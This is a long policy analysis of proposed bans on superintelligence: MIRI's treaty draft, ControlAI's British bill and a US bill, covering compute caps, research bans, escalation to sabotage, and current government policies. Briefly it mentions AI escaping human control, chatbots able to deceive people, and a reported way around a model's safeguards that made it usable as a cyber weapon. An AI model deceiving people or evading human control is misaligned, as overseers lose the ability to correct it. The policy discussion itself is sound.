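| Estimate | Yearly gain | Years until the cap allows 10 times as much | Years until it allows 100 times as much |
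|---|---|---|---|
| Tadepalli | 2.5 | 2.5 | 5.0 |
| Scher and colleagues | 3 | 2.1 | 4.2 |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 2 to 6 | 3.3 to 1.3 | 6.6 to 2.6 |
| Epoch AI | 10 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| MIRI | 16 to 60 | 0.8 to 0.6 | 1.7 to 1.1 |

A rate between three and ten seems most plausible, which would make the treaty's cap ten times too high within one to two years. MIRI's higher figure matters less than it might seem, because it measures how little compute developers need to match models that already exist. They can do this partly by training a small model on a larger one's answers. Epoch AI describes an early example, DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of the original model's performance for 3 percent of the training compute. This method would help someone reproduce today's best models under the cap, but not necessarily build a better one.

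The coalition could respond by lowering the cap. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could lower it immediately for up to 30 days, and the Executive Council could make the change permanent. But the limit on unregistered chips would have to fall too. If it fell by two-thirds each year, it would shrink from 16 H100s to one in two and a half years. At the faster rate, a tenfold fall each year, this would take 14 months. Inspectors would then be looking for equipment that fits under a desk, and soon afterwards for ordinary home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor home computers and think it would be wrong to try.

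### Would a research ban slow this down?

Article VIII of the proposed agreement would restrict research that makes training cheaper. It covers better ways to train general-purpose models, training spread over many sites, and improvements in AI chips and their manufacture. The technical body would decide which of this research to ban and which to allow under supervision. Members could not fund, teach or publish banned research. Work on a specific application, such as diagnosing disease, would remain unrestricted unless it also made AI more capable in general.

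To enforce the ban, officials would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in organisations that might be tempted to break it. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because the leading companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff, and a few hundred of them are probably essential. But about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and millions have some technical knowledge of AI.

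Tadepalli's figures allow a rough estimate of how much a ban would help. Research staff at the leading laboratories has been growing about 2.4-fold a year, so all past research amounts to only about 14 months of work at today's pace. Each doubling of that total has made AI about 2.1 times as efficient, and efficiency now doubles about every nine months. If a treaty halved the pace of research, the total would take more than two years to double. If it cut the pace to a tenth, doubling would take nearly 12 years. Past trends may not hold under a treaty, but the calculation suggests that even a ban that failed to stop all research could slow steady progress considerably.

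The cap on training might also slow research. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that some improvements help mainly in very large models. For training runs of only 10^16 operations, a decade of better methods may have cut the compute needed by a factor of about 20, compared with a published estimate of 22,000 for the field as a whole. If researchers could not run large experiments, they might never notice which methods work best at scale. However, the paper's experiments were tiny, and its conclusions about large models extrapolate from them by a factor of about 100,000. The MIRI cap would also permit fairly large experiments. Epoch AI notes that models improved over the past year without much growth in training compute, which is evidence that progress can continue without larger training runs.

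A research ban is weaker against sudden discoveries. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes 72 percent of the measured gains (on a logarithmic scale) to a single change, the switch from an older design to the transformer, on which nearly all of today's language models are based. A small group could make the next such discovery without attracting attention. Scher and colleagues accept this risk, and also worry that a different approach to AI might need far less compute.

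Better training data is harder to restrict than better designs. Epoch AI suspects that most of the recent gains came from better data. The MIRI draft covers the selection and creation of training data, but companies do much the same work for permitted products. An auditor at Larkspur would struggle to tell whether a better set of medical questions only improved a diagnostic tool or also taught a general model to reason.

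AI could also do the forbidden research. Tadepalli simulated a world with a fixed number of chips and human researchers, and AI progress accelerated indefinitely in 49 percent of the simulations. Tadepalli warns against reading this as a probability, and the model doesn't account for the shortage of compute for training and experiments that the treaty would create. But a government with a hidden cluster and a copy of a leading model would need far fewer of the researchers whom inspectors plan to interview. The research ban would probably have worked better in 2025, when people still had to do most of the research.

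### From complaint to air strike

The MIRI draft gives members a series of steps to take if they suspect cheating:

1. A member complains. The accused country must acknowledge this within 36 hours and explain itself within five days.
2. The Executive Council orders an inspection. The country must admit inspectors within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year.
3. If the Council finds a violation, it can demand more monitoring, make the country give up chips or call for sanctions.
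4. Members impose trade restrictions, freeze assets, refuse visas or appeal to the UN Security Council.
5. As a last resort, a member takes what Article XII calls "Protective Actions". It may sabotage the project by cyberattack, seize the chips, or use military force to disable or destroy them.

A member may skip the earlier steps in an emergency. It must have credible evidence, use no more force than necessary, and publish a statement of what it is attacking and what would make it stop. Conquest and regime change are forbidden. Other members promise not to retaliate against an action that follows these rules.

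The same measures apply to countries that never joined and to those that leave. A country may withdraw with 12 months' notice, but it must first surrender or disable its large chip clusters and the equipment for making more. Scher and colleagues admit this is hard to enforce and mention stronger options, such as switches that would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's chips.

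They state the military option openly because they think a clear threat deters better than a vague one. The threat is most credible against a small country with one large data centre and much less credible against a nuclear power. Countries outside the treaty have also made no promise not to retaliate. Under the presumption in Article II, a company in a non-member country that trained a modest model with 2 × 10^24 operations would count as seeking superintelligence, and only the proportionality requirement would protect it from attack.

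The steps also work poorly against China and the United States, the two countries that matter most. The Executive Council decides by consensus, so either country could block an inspection of its own sites or a finding that it had broken the treaty. Each would still have its own intelligence services, and Article XII lets a member act without the Council's permission, so a dispute between them could go from suspicion to sabotage without a neutral ruling. The draft would be safer if the accused country had no vote on inspections of its own territory, but that would make it harder to persuade either country to sign.

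### Deterrence without a treaty

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang, relies on the threat of sabotage alone. They argue that no great power would let a rival gain a decisive advantage through AI. A threatened country would spy on the rival's project, then disrupt it with cyberattacks, and if necessary bomb the data centres. If every country expects this, none has much to gain from racing to build superintelligence. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

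The main advantage of this approach is that no government has to sign an agreement. It also works on leaders who do not believe that AI could escape human control, since they only have to fear that a rival will control it. The proposal by Scher and colleagues, by contrast, depends on governments accepting that superintelligence threatens everyone, including whoever builds it.

A country that stays below 10^24 operations and admits inspectors knows that it is complying with the MIRI draft. Under deterrence, however, it has to guess which project its rival will find intolerable, and the rival has to guess how far the project has got. Both could also continue at a similar speed, each too weak to dominate the other, until one built something that neither could control. Sabotage works best against large, visible data centres, so the threat of it, like inspections, would become less effective as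 training got cheaper.

A treaty could make sabotage less likely by giving China and the United States better information and an agreed limit. The threat would remain, because if they disagreed about a suspected violation, their last resort under Article XII would be much the same as under deterrence.

### Britain's duty to negotiate

ControlAI's draft British bill takes a more modest approach to the rest of the world. Part 5 requires the Home Secretary to seek an international agreement to prohibit superintelligence and to monitor and restrict its precursors. The agreement should include inspections, let other countries join later and provide ways to induce them to join. The bill sets no compute limit for the treaty and does not mention military action against countries that refuse.

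The Home Secretary would have to convene or co-convene a meeting of ministers at least once every six months, and report to Parliament each year on the international risks and the progress of negotiations. The first report would set out what the government wanted from a treaty and where it might negotiate one.

Within six months of the law passing, the government would also need plans in case someone builds superintelligence anyway, in Britain or abroad. The plans would coordinate the armed forces, intelligence services and police, and keep essential services running. Officials would have to rehearse them every six months. This is a sensible precaution, but if ControlAI is right that a superintelligence could defeat the armed forces and the police, the plans would be useful mainly before anyone finished building one.

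A duty to seek a treaty does not guarantee one. A government that disliked the idea could hold its two meetings a year and achieve nothing, though the reports would at least let Parliament see that. The bill requires the Home Secretary to engage with the Five Eyes (the intelligence alliance of Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) but lets the minister choose which other governments to engage. A Home Secretary could therefore meet that requirement without speaking to a Chinese official, although a worldwide ban could hardly work without China.

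## Would a ban give too much power to governments?

The proposals would give the job of enforcing a ban to the British Home Secretary, a new American department, and an international body led by the United States and China. Some critics accept that superintelligence could be dangerous but still object to giving anyone this much power. They may fear that a regulator will serve political ends, that ministers will have too much discretion, that officials will spy on people and stifle research, or that nobody will be able to remove an international enforcer. A safeguard against one of these dangers may not protect against the others.

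### Capture and political favouritism

In The Blaze's *Bern notice*, the conservative commentator Justin Haskins takes the risks of advanced AI seriously but objects to the regulator that the American bill would create. The argument runs roughly like this:

1. The new department would decide which advanced AI models may exist.
2. AI will shape how people work, learn and get their news, so that decision is worth a great deal to companies and politicians.
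3. Officials who control something so valuable will face pressure to favour well-connected companies or political causes, and some will give in.
4. Therefore the department would sometimes use its powers for purposes that have nothing to do with safety.

Haskins also doubts that the federal government would regulate AI well, citing the Postal Service's $9 billion loss in fiscal year 2025, but concedes that such losses do not prove an AI regulator would fail. The losses are weak evidence because Congress requires the Postal Service to deliver to places where it loses money.

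The worry about favouritism is much stronger, and the bill's wording supports it. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) points out that the bill would outlaw AI that leading companies have already built. If every large developer is breaking the law, officials can choose which one to pursue. Suppose a president dislikes how Larkspur's chatbot answers questions about the last election. The department could not ban the chatbot for those answers, but the bill's forbidden traits include the ability to deceive people, which almost any chatbot has. Officials could enforce that rule against Larkspur but not against a friendlier rival.

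The department's head would sit in the cabinet, so the president could dismiss anyone who refused to go along with this. Sanders and Casar propose a board of AI experts to advise the department independently, but their summary does not give the board power to overrule a decision. Congress could instead create a commission like the one that regulates nuclear power, which has five members serving staggered terms, with at most three from one party. But that structure offers less protection than it used to, because President Trump dismissed a nuclear commissioner in June 2025.

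Haskins would rather leave more of the regulation to the states, because capturing one state's regulator does less damage than capturing a national one. This makes sense for harms that a state can correct later, such as a chatbot giving bad medical advice. State regulation would not stop superintelligence, because a company could move to the state with the weakest rules, and people in the other 49 would share the danger.

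### What could a British minister do alone?

The worry is that everyone in the field would depend on one minister's good judgement if that minister could decide what counts as a crime and who must stop work, and neither Parliament nor the courts could easily overrule those decisions. This concern applies to some powers in ControlAI's draft British bill more than others.

British ministers make detailed rules through regulations, which Parliament can accept or reject but normally cannot amend. Under the affirmative procedure, both Houses must approve a regulation. Under the negative procedure, it becomes law unless either House votes against it, which the House of Commons last did in 1979. Section 39 of the draft applies the negative procedure wherever the bill does not specify another.

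| What the Home Secretary wants to do | Parliament's part |
|---|---|
| Add a new precursor skill | Both Houses must approve |
| Add a new precursor accelerant | Both Houses should have to approve, but the clause contains an error |
| Take a chip supplier off the official register | Both Houses must approve |
| Add a new precursor resource | Takes effect unless a House objects |
| Set the precautions that AI developers must take, and the fines for ignoring them | Takes effect unless a House objects |
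| Hand enforcement to another public authority | Takes effect unless a House objects |
| Issue an emergency direction | None at first, then a written statement at each renewal |
| Issue a suspension notice or send in inspectors | None |

The draft oddly requires the Home Secretary to win a vote in both Houses to stop monitoring one chip supplier, but not to write the precautions for every AI developer in the country. A developer who breaches a precaution may be presumed reckless, and the maximum sentence for reckless development is life imprisonment. The Home Secretary must explain the precautions to Parliament before making them, but it would be safer to require a vote as well.

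The error in the table concerns new accelerants, lines of research that the bill would forbid outright. Section 6(5) requires Parliament's approval for regulations made "under subsection (5)", but the power to make them is in subsection (4). Read literally, the section would let the Home Secretary create a new crime with a possible life sentence under the negative procedure. A court would probably correct such an obvious mistake, but Parliament should not rely on that.

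Under the draft, a six-month emergency direction could be renewed any number of times without a vote in Parliament. Nine renewals would keep a laboratory closed for five years, even if it had never broken the law. By comparison, emergency regulations under Britain's Civil Contingencies Act lapse within seven days of reaching Parliament unless both Houses approve them, and after 30 days even if they do.

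The draft creates no right of appeal, but it does not try to keep the courts out. Larkspur could therefore ask the High Court for judicial review, in which a judge decides whether a minister acted lawfully. The Home Secretary must "reasonably" believe that the conditions for an order exist, so the judge could ask what evidence supported that belief. The judge would not normally decide whether the model was dangerous, though, and British courts give ministers a lot of latitude on national security. The order would usually stay in force during the case, which could ruin a small company even if it won.

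Larkspur might also have trouble finding out what it was accused of. An emergency direction must specify the evidence or assessment behind it. But if that evidence came from an inspector's secret test, section 25 lets the Home Secretary disclose only general conclusions. A security-cleared lawyer could examine the full results on the company's behalf, as already happens in some British terrorism cases.

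Ministers could not imprison anyone on their own authority. Serious offences would require a jury trial, and Parliament could repeal the law by a simple majority. The draft gives the Home Secretary too much power to stop work for long periods, but it leaves the minister subject to control and removal.

### Would governments have to obey the ban?

A ban that exempted governments would create the monopoly that critics fear. Governments could close every private AI lab and build the most powerful AI in secret.

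The British draft tries to prevent this. Parts 2 and 3, which forbid superintelligence and restrict its precursors, bind the Crown, meaning the government and its departments. Part 4, which contains the penalties, inspections and orders to stop, has no clause binding the Crown. British courts presume that a law does not bind the Crown unless Parliament states or clearly implies that it does. A secret Ministry of Defence project to build superintelligence would therefore be illegal, but an inspector probably could not demand entry to it.

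A further problem arises if the project belongs to MI5, the domestic intelligence service, because the Home Secretary is responsible for MI5 and would also enforce the ban. Parliament could fix this by binding the Crown to Part 4 and having an outside body inspect the government. The draft already requires ministers to show their full emergency plans to Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee, which can read secret material, so the committee could also receive the inspection reports.

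Sanders and Casar's summary forbids any "person or entity" from developing superintelligence and does not mention the government's own projects. That matters because the Supreme Court presumes that "person" in a federal law does not include the federal government. "Entity" is broader, but it would be much better for the law to state clearly that the ban covers the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies than to leave courts to interpret the word. The main penalties, such as dissolving a company, would still not work against these agencies. Congress would have to rely on its control of their budgets, on inspectors general and on officials' personal liability.

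The MIRI agreement, drafted by Scher and colleagues, is the clearest of the three on paper. Under Article I, each member promises not to develop superintelligence and to stop others within its borders from developing it. The training limits have no general exception for armed forces. But China and the United States could veto inspections of their own sites.

### Surveillance and free inquiry

To enforce a ban, officials have to know who is using large amounts of computing power and what some researchers are working on. Governments that collect such information for one purpose may later use it for another. Researchers who know that officials are watching may also avoid lawful work that looks suspicious. If so, a ban would reduce people's privacy and prevent some discoveries in areas unrelated to superintelligence.

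The privacy problem depends heavily on how many people are monitored. MIRI's threshold of 16 advanced chips would exempt nearly all individuals. The British draft sets no minimum, so designated suppliers would have to record even their smallest customers. A newspaper that rented a few chips to search leaked government documents would appear in records that the Home Secretary could demand. Parliament could easily exempt small customers.

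The draft contains some real protections. Officials may use what they collect only to carry out the Act or to investigate offences under it, so they could not pass the newspaper's records to the tax authorities. Inspectors may not use these powers to enter a home, though they can enter an office without a judge's warrant. The Home Secretary may share information from the annual international report with any foreign government if that would materially reduce the risk. The sharing must be necessary and proportionate, but Britain could do little if a foreign government misused the information.

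Free inquiry is harder to protect because a ban is meant to stop some research. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is "normally a bad idea" and defend it only as a necessity. Their agreement would forbid people to publish or teach some AI training methods. The British draft has no exemption for universities. A computer scientist who published a better way to train models to find software flaws could face prosecution, even if the goal was to fix those flaws.

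The American restrictions on publishing nuclear research that Scher and colleagues cite are a weak precedent. In 1979 the US government persuaded a judge to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work, but it dropped the case after other publications printed similar material. A law against publishing AI research would face the same First Amendment challenge and cover a much larger field.

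Restricting research would, however, protect privacy, because more efficient training methods would force governments to monitor ever smaller groups of chips. Governments therefore have to choose between more control over researchers now and more surveillance of everyone later. Purpose limits and exemptions for small users would ease this tradeoff but not remove it.

### An enforcer that nobody can remove

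Critics of an international ban can argue that a body strong enough to stop superintelligence anywhere must be able to coerce any country, and could also resist attempts to abolish it. On this argument, the world would avoid a machine it couldn't control but create a government it couldn't control either.

The MIRI draft does not create a world government of that kind. The members of the Executive Council would fund its technical body, which would have no army. The Council would appoint the director-general for four years, renewable once, and could recall them. A recall would presumably need consensus, like the Council's other active decisions, so China could block the United States from dismissing a director-general. The United States could still veto any of the director-general's decisions.

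The United States and China would hold power that nobody could remove. Other members could not vote them off the Council, and a country that wanted to leave would first have to give up its large groups of chips. Scher and colleagues want the ban to last until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous, but if the Council has to agree by consensus that this has happened, either the United States or China could keep the restrictions in place indefinitely. A country that was behind in AI research might have good reason to do so.

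Smaller countries are also in a weak position today. Brazil, for example, has no say over whether an American or Chinese company builds superintelligence. It would still have little say under the treaty, but the rules would bind the two countries most likely to build superintelligence. From Brazil's point of view, that is a fair reply as long as the treaty's founders obey the rules.

Lifting the ban could also concentrate power. Scher and colleagues suggest a cautious, globally monitored project to develop advanced AI as one condition for lifting it. If that project succeeded, whoever directed it might control the world's only superintelligence. Scher and colleagues suggest that leaders may want to deal with the concentration of power before lifting the ban, but do not explain who would govern the project. Countries should settle that before they sign, because they would have little bargaining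 power after giving up their chips.

### Is resilience safer than restriction?

The best-known scholarly version of the objection comes from the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue against trying to keep powerful AI in a few trusted hands. Their reasoning is roughly this:

1. Restricting who may hold a technology leaves society dependent on a few holders.
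2. Each holder is then a single point of failure, since one theft, fault or abuse can harm everyone at once.
3. The restrictions will eventually leak, and a society that relied on them will have neglected its other defences.
4. Therefore governments should concentrate on resilience, which means making society better able to withstand and recover from harm, whoever has the technology.

In practice this means fixing software faster, preparing for pandemics, requiring companies to report accidents, and helping defenders use AI. Many people in different places can do this work, so it doesn't put any single official in control of AI.

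Premises 1 and 2 are most convincing against licensing, which would leave the best AI to the companies that got licences. They apply much less to a ban that binds everyone, since no company or government would have a superintelligence that someone could steal or misuse. A universal ban has a different single point of failure, which is enforcement. If a secret project succeeded, the rest of the world would have no comparable AI to defend itself with.

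Scher and colleagues reply that some technologies favour the attacker so strongly that nobody can build an adequate defence. Biological weapons may be an example, because designing a new virus could be much quicker than vaccinating billions of people. Even where an adequate defence is possible, attackers may strike before it is ready. They think it "overwhelmingly likely" that advanced AI will lead to at least one catastrophic technology that is too hard to defend against, but they do not show that it is this likely. Still, for anyone who thinks extinction is possible, even a modest chance of such a technology would be a serious problem for relying on resilience alone.

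Most of the disagreement comes from different forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, like electricity, with people remaining in control. If they are right, society has time to adapt, and a ban would create dangers for little benefit. If AI soon automates AI research, as some company heads expect, the time to adapt could be very short. Progress in 2026 makes Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast look less likely than it did when they wrote it, though AI can still advance quickly in the laboratory and spread slowly outside it.

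A government could pursue both policies. Better software and faster vaccines would be useful under a ban, especially if it failed, and a delay would leave more time to develop them. The British draft already includes accident reporting and protection for whistle-blowers, both of which Narayanan and Kapoor favour.

### Where would power gather without a ban?

Supporters of a ban reply that having no ban would be worse. Scher and colleagues admit that governments could abuse the monitoring in their proposed agreement, but say that without it, a private company will probably build superintelligence with little public oversight. If its builders could control it, perhaps one to ten people would hold more economic and military power than anyone in history, and voters might never be able to take that power back.

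In The Patriot Post's *Sanders Wants to Criminalize AI* (2026), Thomas Gallatin accuses Sanders of confusion for warning both that AI is escaping the companies' control and that a few "Big Tech oligarchs" will use it to decide everyone's future. Gallatin asks which of these is the problem. It is reasonable to worry about both, because nobody knows yet whether people will be able to control superintelligence. In the sponsors' press release, printed by the Orlando Advocate, Casar warns of superintelligence "wielded by the wrong humans or by rogue AI".

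The reply works against anyone who thinks superintelligence is near and would leave its development to the companies. A minister who can shut down laboratories is dangerous, but voters can vote out a minister and might not be able to remove the owner of a superintelligence. The reply is weaker against Gallatin, who considers a new agency a bigger problem than any realistic threat from the technology. It also does not justify every power in the bills, because a badly drafted law could do a lot of harm without preventing superintelligence.

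A ban could strengthen the companies that are ahead today. The MIRI draft would let people keep using existing models, including some trained with a hundred times more compute than it would allow for new ones. A new company could not lawfully train a competing model on that scale. More efficient training methods would gradually close the gap, but until then the law could protect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google from new competitors. Governments could require these companies to offer their models to other businesses on equal terms, but none of the three proposals appears to do so.

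### Does a ban need less discretion than a licence?

An official who issues licences has something valuable to give each time a company applies. Under a simple ban, the legislature makes one decision for everyone, and inspectors only have to check whether anyone has broken the law. Companies would have less reason to befriend a regulator with no licences to offer. Licensing can also help large companies keep out small ones, which may not be able to afford the paperwork.

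This is a good argument for a simple rule, such as a ban on all training above 10^25 operations, but the actual proposals are much more complicated. The American bill replaces its pause with a licensing system for advanced models. The British draft lets the Home Secretary define the forbidden skills and choose the precautions. Even MIRI's numerical limits come with a list of approved methods, and the technical body may grant exceptions. A flat ban on superintelligence may give officials less discretion than a licensing system would, but the rules on precursors restore most of it.

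Legislators could remove some of this discretion by writing the yearly adjustment of the compute threshold into law instead of leaving it to the head of the new department. The law could lower the threshold to a third of its previous level each year, the rate at which Scher and colleagues assume the compute needed to train an equally capable model falls. A limit of 10^25 operations would then reach about 1.1 × 10^24 after two years without any official choosing the number. If the rate turned out to be wrong, Congress would have to vote to change it, which would be slower than a decision by the department head but much harder for one company to influence.

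### Which safeguards would help?

Haskins ends by asking what would stop a powerful regulator from abusing its authority. For Britain, the most useful safeguard would be quick, independent review of orders to stop work. The Investigatory Powers Act 2016 already requires a judge to approve a warrant to intercept someone's messages before it takes effect, or within three working days in urgent cases. The Home Secretary could likewise shut down a dangerous model immediately, but the order would lapse after three working days unless a judge with technical advisers confirmed it. Larkspur should then be able to appeal to a tribunal that can examine the facts for itself.

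Expiry dates, or sunset clauses, would suit the enforcement powers better than the ban itself. If the ban ended on a fixed date, companies could prepare to resume work then, whether or not anyone had made superintelligence safe. Parliament could keep the ban but require a vote every two years to renew the minister's powers and every six months to keep any emergency direction in force.

Sunset clauses do not guarantee that powers will end. The US Congress put expiry dates on several surveillance powers in the Patriot Act of 2001 and then kept renewing them until 2020. But one of those deadlines forced a debate in 2015, after Edward Snowden had revealed how widely the government was using the law, and Congress ended the bulk collection of Americans' phone records.

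Dividing authority would reduce the risk of favouritism. One body could write the rules, another could test the models, and a third could decide on penalties, so that a company or politician would have to influence all of them. The British draft lets the Home Secretary write the rules, test models and order laboratories to close. The American department would likewise write the rules, review models and order companies to disable them. Divided authority could slow the response to an emergency, so one official should still be able to order a short stop.

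An international body is harder to restrain in this way, because China and the United States, whose vetoes limit it, are also the countries it most needs to inspect. Other member countries could at least elect some of the Council, publish their own assessments and vote every few years on whether the ban is still necessary. China and the United States may refuse to be bound by such a vote, but they would then have to defend the ban publicly to countries whose cooperation they need.

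The American sponsors will soon have a chance to add safeguards. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* reports that Sanders intends to revive the bill when the new Congress meets in January. A clause that expressly covers federal agencies would be a good first addition, since it would not weaken the ban and would address the fear that the federal government wants superintelligence for itself.

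## Does a ban conflict with the policies governments already have?

Supporters of a ban have to persuade governments that have already chosen other policies. They face the most open opposition in the United States, where President Trump rejects both slower development and international control. Leaders in Britain, China and the European Union sound more like the campaigners when they talk about the danger, but none has proposed banning superintelligence.

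### The United States: voluntary testing

Trump set out the current federal approach on 2 June 2026 in Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It directs the National Security Agency to decide which AI models count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their ability to find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. A developer may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.

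Some officials wanted to make this testing mandatory. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) reports that David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was Trump's AI adviser until March, secured the voluntary version and the 30-day limit.

Larkspur, the imaginary chatbot company, could therefore decline to take part and release its successor model anyway. The order would not cover the model if it was poor at hacking, even if it could automate AI research, which is what campaigners worry about most. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps if major developers refuse to join, officials define covered models too narrowly, or the review is too short to find the risks.

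The part of the order that conflicts most directly with a ban is section 3(c), which says that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The Sanders–Casar bill would require government authorisation for advanced models even after its pause ended. But section 3(c) applies only to powers created by that section of the order, so officials can still use other laws to restrict a model, and Congress can still pass a licensing law or a ban.

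Congress also has a milder option, a discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026. It would set up transparency rules and security testing for frontier models and override state rules on AI. That could block efforts to ban superintelligence state by state. It would not prevent a later federal ban, because one Congress cannot bind the next.

Trump's speeches go further than the order. On 19 September he announced an "AI Force", modelled on the Space Force from his first term, and promised not to "hinder or stifle" the industry's growth (CBS News, *Trump vows to form "AI Force"*, 2026). Three days later he told the United Nations General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" to control AI (Gulf News, *Trump brands global AI rules a 'globalist scheme' in UN address*). That position rules out the United States joining anything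 like the technical body in the MIRI treaty, which would inspect American data centres.

By 4 October the AI Force had become the Super Intelligence Force, a group of officials led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its task, in Trump's words, is to "ensure that America continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence" (CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*). The Department of Artificial Intelligence in the Sanders–Casar bill would have nearly the opposite task.

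The Force also oversees the voluntary accord that six companies signed in September. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of December and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. The White House has considered making the accord legally binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. A binding accord would still regulate how companies check their models without limiting how capable the models become.

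### What Washington already forbids

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed an order that disclaimed mandatory licensing, his Commerce Department told Anthropic by letter that it needed a licence to give any foreign national access to its two most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The requirement covered even foreign employees working in the United States. Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that Anthropic had no reliable way to sort its users by nationality, so within hours it switched both models off for everyone.

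Sacks said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a way around Fable's safeguards that made the model usable as a cyber weapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the method exposed only a few minor software flaws, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find.

The government relied on export law, which normally restricts the sale of things like missile parts and advanced chips. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls this use unprecedented. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 the Commerce Department had advised that using software over the internet was not an export if no code or technical knowledge was transferred. In January the House had passed a bill to extend export law to remote access, which suggests many legislators thought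 the department did not yet have this power. An Anthropic customer sued to overturn the order.

On 26 June the department exempted some trusted partners and Anthropic's own foreign staff from the rule on Mythos 5. It lifted the controls four days later, and Anthropic restored access to Fable (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government had also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

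The administration has claimed the power to withdraw a leading AI model worldwide without a vote in Congress or a published standard, so it does not object in principle to restricting AI models. That weakens the argument that a ban would bring an unfamiliar kind of government control into a free market.

But the letter is a poor precedent for a ban in other ways. It restricted who could use two finished models but did not forbid Anthropic from training better ones, and it lasted only 18 days. It also supports the fear of favouritism, because the Pentagon was already in a legal fight with Anthropic, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, publicly celebrated the order. Rozenshtein concludes that Congress should set meaningful standards and a defined process if the government is going to switch models on and off. Both supporters and opponents of a ban could accept that conclusion.

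### Britain: agreement on the danger

The British government has refused to back Alex Sobel's bill partly because it argues that cutting off a model in Britain would not stop people in other countries from building or misusing it. A government spokesperson made this argument in response to a proposal by peers in September for a power to shut down a dangerous AI system in an emergency, according to LBC's *UK Government rejects call for 'kill switch' to stop attack by rogue AI* (2026). Officials were instead exploring "targeted interventions" for the most serious risks. They said that any measures would have to be proportionate but did not describe them.

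The spokesperson was right that Britain cannot protect itself from a foreign superintelligence by acting alone. But the bill would also oblige the government to seek an international prohibition, which this objection does not address. The objection is also a weak reason not to restrict British laboratories, since a country can stop contributing to a danger even if it cannot end that danger by itself.

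The government has also failed to keep a milder promise. Labour promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models" in its 2024 manifesto (quoted in LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation*, 2025), but no such bill has appeared. A licensing law would fulfil this promise, so Labour MPs can demand that the government keep it without asking for a ban.

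By the end of November Prime Minister Andy Burnham sounded much more like the campaigners. He told a committee of MPs on 30 November that AI was nearing a "tipping point" at which it could build better AI without human direction. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out the four guardrails on which he wants international agreement:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
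- Developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

Burnham hopes that the G20, a group of the world's largest economies, will sign these as a "Manchester Compact" in November 2027, at the end of Britain's year as chair. None of the four forbids superintelligence. The first could amount to a ban if nobody knows how to keep a superintelligence under control, because no developer could then build one without violating it. Burnham has not publicly drawn that conclusion.

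Section 6 of the British bill, which bans AI research that runs without human approval, is the part closest to his speech. The government could adopt that rule without the rest of the bill. If it does not, it will remain lawful for a British laboratory to cross the tipping point the government has warned about.

Much of Burnham's warning came from the AI Security Institute. According to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026), the institute believes, but is not certain, that AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee it. The institute's budget is about eight times that of its American counterpart. Ministers use it to gather evidence, which is how Kanishka Narayan, now the AI safety minister, described its role in December 2025 (Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025)). It depends on the companies' cooperation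 and has no power to stop anything. If it became the inspector under a ban, companies might show it less than they do now.

### China: human control, but whose?

Xi Jinping has repeatedly said that AI must stay under human control. He said so at a conference in Shanghai in July, and at the White House on 24 September he spoke of ensuring that "the development of AI is always under human control" (Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026)). He has also said that no single country should dominate AI and called for international cooperation on developing it.

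A campaigner could quote these statements to support a treaty, but none of them names a system China would refuse to build. Amodei's essay on pacing treats authoritarian states as a danger in themselves. Stanisland Magazine's *AI Bill* (2026) reports that when it was published, the Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun responded that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global governance. Chinese officials may object less to restraint than to a plan in which democracies first agree among themselves and then approach China.

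Chinese law already controls AI tightly in some respects. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the public have had to follow rules on content, and services that could influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms. These rules exempt systems that a company develops but does not offer to the public in China, so a laboratory could train a superintelligence for its own use without breaking them. A ban would require China to regulate research inside laboratories, which is a bigger change than adding another condition for release.

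### The European Union: manage the risk

The EU has the most developed binding law. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations carries "systemic risk". The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The Commission can fine a developer that does not comply and can order it to restrict or withdraw a model.

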